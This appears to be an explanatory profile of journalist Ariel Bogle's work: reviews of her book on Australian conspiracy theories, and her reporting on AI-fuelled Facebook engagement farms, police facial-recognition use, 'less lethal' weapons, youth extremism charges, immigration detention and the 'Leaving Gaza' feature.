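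The objection applies most strongly to the Christchurch material, because the gunman wrote his manifesto for publicity and the authors examine it closely. They warn readers that his statements are propaganda, "calculated to gain notoriety". That is a reason to quote him cautiously, but the warning doesn't remove the risk of giving him publicity. But they could hardly have made their case about Australia's "great forgetting" without discussing what he believed.

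Neither author seems to have answered the objection directly. Bogle came closest on Get Real, where she said people need "a sense of purpose" when they wade into such material, but she was talking about protecting their mental health. The book's account of Evans offers a better defence. Channel 7 kept him on a popular cooking show while he promoted increasingly outlandish diets, and dropped him only after he shared a meme associated with Nazis. The network helped him by making him a celebrity, which is very different from what a critical book does.

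Tan praised the book as well researched and admired the care the authors take with their subjects. She also complained of clumsy editing and wanted them to ask who benefits when someone calls an idea a conspiracy theory. In a note to readers, they acknowledge that the term is "loaded" and that people use it to dismiss real conspiracies. But Tan thinks they lose sight of this later, for example when they pass quickly over MKUltra, the CIA's real mind-control programme, to discuss Gareth Train's fantasies about it. Her criticism is fair, because their own definition covers both true and false theories.

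De reads the book as a portrait of the far right, calls it "good journalism" and thinks its main argument, that mainstream politicians and media often bolster far-right views, is important. But De objects that the authors are "somewhat stuck in the Covid era". Nationalism, protectionism and hostility to immigration do not depend on conspiracy theories, so a book about conspiracy theories can't fully explain the far right.

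That is true, but Bogle and Wilson set out to write about a wider group. A veteran fighting a government department, or an Indigenous defendant trying pseudolaw in court, need not belong to the far right. De also says they cannot explain where far-right politics come from or how to fight them, and recommends socialist struggle. Bogle and Wilson offer a partial answer in the Kill Your Darlings interview, where they ask governments to improve "material conditions" and stop scapegoating people for political convenience. De would presumably find this too mild. Young called the book "an essential read" but also thought it left readers without conclusive answers.

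## What does she investigate at Guardian Australia, and where does AI come in?

In June 2026, Bogle reported on 14 large public Facebook groups that supported Pauline Hanson's party, One Nation. Her analysis suggested that overseas creators, particularly in Indonesia and India, ran most of the groups or supplied much of their content. Journalist.net, a database that summarises reporters' articles, lists the story under a headline about foreign "meme factories".

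Experts told her that the groups might be engagement farms, which are sets of pages or accounts that post provocative material to earn money from the attention it draws. A creator makes an image with AI, or copies a post from One Nation, and puts it in a group full of Hanson's supporters, who react, comment and argue. Meta, which owns Facebook, runs a programme that pays creators according to engagement, so an angry comment can earn the creator as much as a friendly one. Some groups can also earn money from advertising or subscriptions.

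The groups give creators a ready-made audience. Someone in Indonesia with no Australian followers can post to thousands of Australians. Much of the material in the 14 groups was outrage bait, often with Islamophobic themes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) investigated a similar British page, Britain Today, and quoted the explanation that social media algorithms favour posts that get strong reactions, and that creators have learned that xenophobic and anti-establishment stories get those reactions most efficiently.

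One of the 14 groups also had a link to an account that impersonated federal MP David Farley and promoted cryptocurrency investment advice. This looks more like ordinary fraud than engagement farming, since the money would come from victims rather than Meta.

### The creator's side

Two months later Bogle and Aqwam F Hanifan published an interview with one of the creators, a woman in West Java whom they call Adira. She posts AI-generated images and questions about Islam in groups devoted to Hanson and to the American conservative Charlie Kirk. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta's creator program pays Indonesian accounts* (2026), a summary in a trade newsletter, she doesn't follow politics in either country and doesn't know who leads them. She finds new groups through Facebook's recommendations and through Indonesian chat groups, where creators swap tips on which Facebook groups pay best. "The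 Pauline group has great dollars," she says in a passage that DW Innovation (2026), a unit of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, quoted on Mastodon.

The interview is good evidence of motive, but it supports only part of the June report. Adira seems to be a supplier who posts in groups that other people run. Her account shows that Indonesians are filling these groups for money, though not who set the groups up or who decides what stays on the page. She is also just one of thousands, according to the Guardian's headline.

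AI clearly helps someone in Adira's position, because a creator who knows almost nothing about Hanson can generate images of her looking indignant. But the business doesn't depend on AI. Copying a party's posts requires none, and the Balkan scammers ASPI described were already making money from Australian Facebook users in 2019. They had to lure people to other sites, though, while Adira can stay on Facebook and collect her money from Meta, which is much simpler.

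Adira's work also differs from influence for hire because she has no client. Bogle and Hanifan consulted researchers who connect it with Indonesia's "buzzer" economy, in which people who need the money amplify political messages online. A buzzer working for a politician has to promote that politician's message, whereas Adira can stop posting about Hanson at any time if another group pays better. Her work is hard to classify by the usual definition of disinformation, since she may not care whether anyone believes her posts as long as they respond.

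Other investigators found much the same trade elsewhere, which makes Bogle's findings more credible:

- In March 2026, RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026) described a study by the ABC's verification team of some 370 images that 14 foreign-run Facebook accounts had posted in one week. More than half featured Hanson. (These were 14 accounts, and have no known connection with Bogle's 14 groups.)
- In April, The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) reported on Facebook pages managed from Vietnam that promoted AI-generated articles on websites designed for profit, closer to the older content-farm model.
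- ISD's *Hate for profit*, by a research group that studies extremism, identified more than 100 Facebook pages and groups run from Sri Lanka that posted anti-migrant material aimed at Britain. Together they had more than 1.6 million followers.

This doesn't mean that One Nation's support is fake. An engagement farm earns money only if real people respond, and the Australians in these groups may have held their views long before they joined. The farms probably change how much hostile material those people see, but nobody has measured whether that affects how they vote.

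### What Meta and One Nation did

After the Guardian contacted Meta, the company removed the account impersonating Farley and said it would review the groups for breaches of its policies. By August it had suspended seven of the 14 groups. One Nation said people had been impersonating its members for years, but declined to answer detailed questions. It addressed the Farley account but did not mention the groups, some of which were giving the party free publicity by copying its posts.

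Suspending groups is unlikely to solve the problem while the payments continue, because creators who already trade tips on the best groups can move to new ones within days. Researchers told Bogle and Hanifan that Meta's payment model encourages this behaviour, and Meta did not answer their questions, according to Shopifreaks. The company says it paid creators nearly US$3 billion in 2025. Only Meta can say how much of that went to people posting about politics in countries they don't live in.

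### Deepfakes and face searches

Most of Bogle's known reporting on AI is about what people do to others with it. In *The deeply troubling world of deepfakes*, a Guardian podcast episode presented by Nour Haydar, she discussed a case in Victoria in which somebody used AI to turn innocuous social media photos of dozens of female students into fake nude images. The harm did not depend on viewers believing the images were real.

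She has also investigated the Australian Federal Police's use of facial recognition. In July 2020, when Bogle was a technology reporter at the ABC, the broadcaster obtained internal police documents about Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photos from sites such as Facebook without people's consent. Its software searches that collection for a face the user uploads. The New Daily's copy of the ABC story, *Documents reveal AFP's use of controversial facial recognition technology Clearview AI* (2020), has no byline, so it may or may not be her work, but her later reporting follows directly from it.

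The federal police had first denied any ties to Clearview, then admitted in April 2020 that officers had accepted a free trial. The documents showed that they had run it loosely. Officers began using the tool in early November 2019. One ran it on a personal phone, apparently without security approval. A colleague who asked whether the information security team had raised concerns was told they hadn't "gone down that path yet". Another officer, amused by the public denials, suggested that someone should tell the media. The force ordered everyone to stop on 22 January 2020, four days after The New York Times exposed the company.

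The documents also seem to contradict each other. A briefing note for executives said that officers had used Clearview operationally only once, to find a suspected victim of imminent sexual assault. But staff at the force's child exploitation centre had searched for five "persons of interest", and one officer wrote in December that a mugshot had produced a match with a suspect's Instagram account. The force may have counted these searches as tests. If so, its tests were hard to distinguish from using the tool on suspects. The force admitted that it did not know how many searches its officers had made.

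The privacy commissioner ruled on the trial in December 2021. OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance* (2021) records her finding that the police broke the government's privacy code by failing to assess the risks before using the tool. They also lacked adequate procedures for making sure this was done.

Bogle later made her own freedom of information request for Guardian Australia. It showed 742 connections from inside the federal police to PimEyes, a website that searches for faces, and 35 to a similar site, FaceCheck.ID, between January and August of one year. A connection is not the same as a search, so these figures say little about how many people officers tried to identify. Senators then asked about it at a hearing, and iTnews' *Australian Federal Police officers using more online face search tools* reports the force's breakdown of about 41 users:

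| What the users said they were doing | Number of users |
|---|---|
| Research and browsing | 27 |
| Learning what AI tools were available | 8 |
| Testing the sites | 3 |
| Potentially working on active investigations | 3 |

The last three had used the sites only about ten times, nine of them on PimEyes, and had perhaps uploaded one photo. It was more worrying that the force's leaders had not known about any of it. The chief operating officer, Charlotte Tressler, told the senators that the force had been "surprised" and had learned of the use only while answering Bogle's request.

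This is the clearest case of an official change following her work on AI. Tressler announced a stocktake of all the force's technology, wrote to every command about the rules and set up a new area to oversee AI and emerging technologies. Some caution is reasonable, because the force had made similar promises after Clearview. It had restricted free trials and put one team in charge of evaluating new tools, but officers had still accessed PimEyes.

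Bogle told the Kennedy Foundation that reporters need to understand the algorithms and surveillance tools on their beats, and the case also gives that view some support. A police reporter who had never heard of PimEyes would have had little reason to ask whether officers were visiting it. Bogle does not appear to have commented publicly on AI safety, alignment or catastrophic risk from AI.

### Weapons the police won't describe

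Bogle also listed weapons among the technologies that police reporters should understand, and in 2026 she investigated those that Australian police call "less lethal". They include Tasers, chemical irritants, flashbangs, stinger grenades and launchers that fire foam or baton rounds. Police use them on protesters and other members of the public, and they can cause serious injury or death. Bogle discussed them with her colleague Nino Bucci on the Guardian's podcast in March, when courts were examining the role of such weapons in three deaths.

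The main article, which Journalist.net lists as *Revealed: the 'less lethal' weapons Australian police don't want you to know about*, followed in June. Police forces often refused to say which models of these weapons they owned, who made them or when officers could use them, so the article drew on protest footage, tender documents, court records, inquests and police data.

Experts and legal advocates told the Guardian that many of the weapons are inaccurate and that police increasingly use them to disperse crowds or make people comply, rather than in place of a gun. The second claim is the most important in the investigation, because the usual defence of a Taser is that the officer would otherwise have fired a gun. It is also the hardest to prove, because the forces' data are inconsistent and confidential settlements and suppression orders hide many of the lawsuits. The secrecy is well documented.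 The rise in routine use is plausible, and better police figures could confirm or refute it.

### Children and extremist material

Bogle studied how extremists raise money while she was at ASPI, and wrote about their beliefs in *Conspiracy Nation*. At the Guardian she has also reported on the effects of the state's efforts to stop extremism early. In March 2026 she reported that police were charging Australian children under laws against possessing violent extremist material, even when there was no evidence that the child intended terrorism. Some of the children were autistic and had difficulties with language and social understanding.

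The court records she used covered very different cases, involving Islamic State propaganda, violent videos and bomb-making material. Prosecutors dropped some charges and courts diverted some children from prosecution, while others pleaded guilty. Legal bodies and experts said the laws were unclear and could hinder rehabilitation. They also warned that families might stop asking for help. This last objection seems especially strong, since a parent who finds a child with such a video is often the first person able to intervene, and may say nothing if asking for help could lead to a criminal charge.

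Police defend the offences as a way to intervene before a child becomes dangerous. Two of Bogle's other stories show why they might want to. In April she covered a British inquiry which found that Axel Rudakubana had probably watched footage of a 2024 stabbing in Sydney shortly before he killed three girls in Southport. In July she wrote about 764, an online network in which young people groom and blackmail other children into self-harm, sexual exploitation and violence. It belongs to a looser scene known as the Com, and she reported at least 295 arrests linked to the Com in 33 countries.

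These stories support early intervention, but they don't settle whether a possession charge is the right way to intervene. The inquiry also blamed several agencies for failing to recognise the risk Rudakubana posed. In a network like 764, a child with horrific material on his phone may be a perpetrator, a victim or both, and possession alone doesn't show which.

Her other story about extremism that June was about two researchers in New Zealand, Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski, who said they had found previously unknown comments by the Christchurch gunman on the message board 4chan. The comments seemed to show long-held racist beliefs and growing involvement with Australia's far-right scene. If the researchers have identified the right man, the comments strengthen the case that Bogle and Cam Wilson made in their book against treating him as someone radicalised elsewhere.

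### Detention and a resort in Timor-Leste

Some of Bogle's recent work has little to do with technology. Through 2026 she reported on Management and Training Corporation (MTC), an American company whose subsidiary, Secure Journeys, runs Australia's onshore immigration detention centres under a A$2.3 billion contract. Journalist.net lists these stories under her name but does not list other contributors, so colleagues may share the credit.

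Internal documents and regulators' findings described severe understaffing, missed medical appointments and more than a dozen escapes or attempted escapes. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, had privately reprimanded MTC's president in September 2025, but the problems continued. The workplace safety regulator, Comcare, found foreseeable risks to workers and detainees, and warned that the department had not made sure its contractor obeyed safety law.

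In August the Guardian reported that a Chinese woman in her thirties had died by suicide in the Melbourne centre less than 24 hours after officials detained her. The Australian Border Force had warned Secure Journeys that she was at risk. China's embassy made formal representations to Australia, and Victoria's police and coroner are investigating. The central question for the coroner is whether the company acted on the warning.

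The Border Force confirmed that it had fined MTC for 12 escapes but would not disclose the amount, citing commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fine was large enough to matter to a company with a contract of that size. MTC responded to the escapes by ordering staff to handcuff every detainee during transport unless there was a medical reason not to. Understaffing was at least part of the cause of the escapes, so the order makes detainees bear much of the burden of the company's failures.

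In a separate investigation, the Guardian and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, an international network of reporters, examined plans for a luxury cryptocurrency resort in Timor-Leste. They reported alleged links between three people formerly involved in the resort and Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that US authorities accuse of running scam compounds with forced labour. Prince Group denies this. The resort's shareholders said they had removed the three after the United States imposed sanctions.

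Within weeks, the story led opposition members of Timor-Leste's parliament to ask President José Ramos-Horta why he had given a diplomatic passport to Lin Xiaofan, a businessman who promoted the resort. Lin denies any wrongdoing. Ramos-Horta said he had seen no evidence that organised crime had established itself in Timor-Leste, but he accepted that the country was vulnerable.

### How the team made "Leaving Gaza"

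"Leaving Gaza", the feature that won Bogle's team a Walkley and a Kennedy Award, began while she was speaking to people with relatives in Gaza. She noticed that they were using WhatsApp, Instagram and email to tell the world what was happening and to stay in touch. She and Rafqa Touma looked for someone who would share those conversations. They found two friends, one in Gaza and the other in the United States at the time, and followed their messages as the war went on.

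Bogle told the Kennedy Foundation that the team wanted something more immersive than an ordinary feature quoting the messages, to bring the story to Australian readers and hold their attention against everything else on their phones. The Guardian had no template for this. Its content management system, the software reporters normally use to publish text and pictures, could not handle a page with moving text, images and interactive elements, so the developers wrote the code from scratch.

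The format suits the subject because readers meet the two friends much as the friends met each other during the war, through messages on a screen. But it ties up a large team on a single story, and Bogle doesn't think most stories need it. She said a simple 700-word article can sometimes achieve just as much.

The project also depended on Hamada and Nahed letting strangers read their private conversations. When the team won its Kennedy Award, Bogle said they were thinking of the pair, who were still living with the war.
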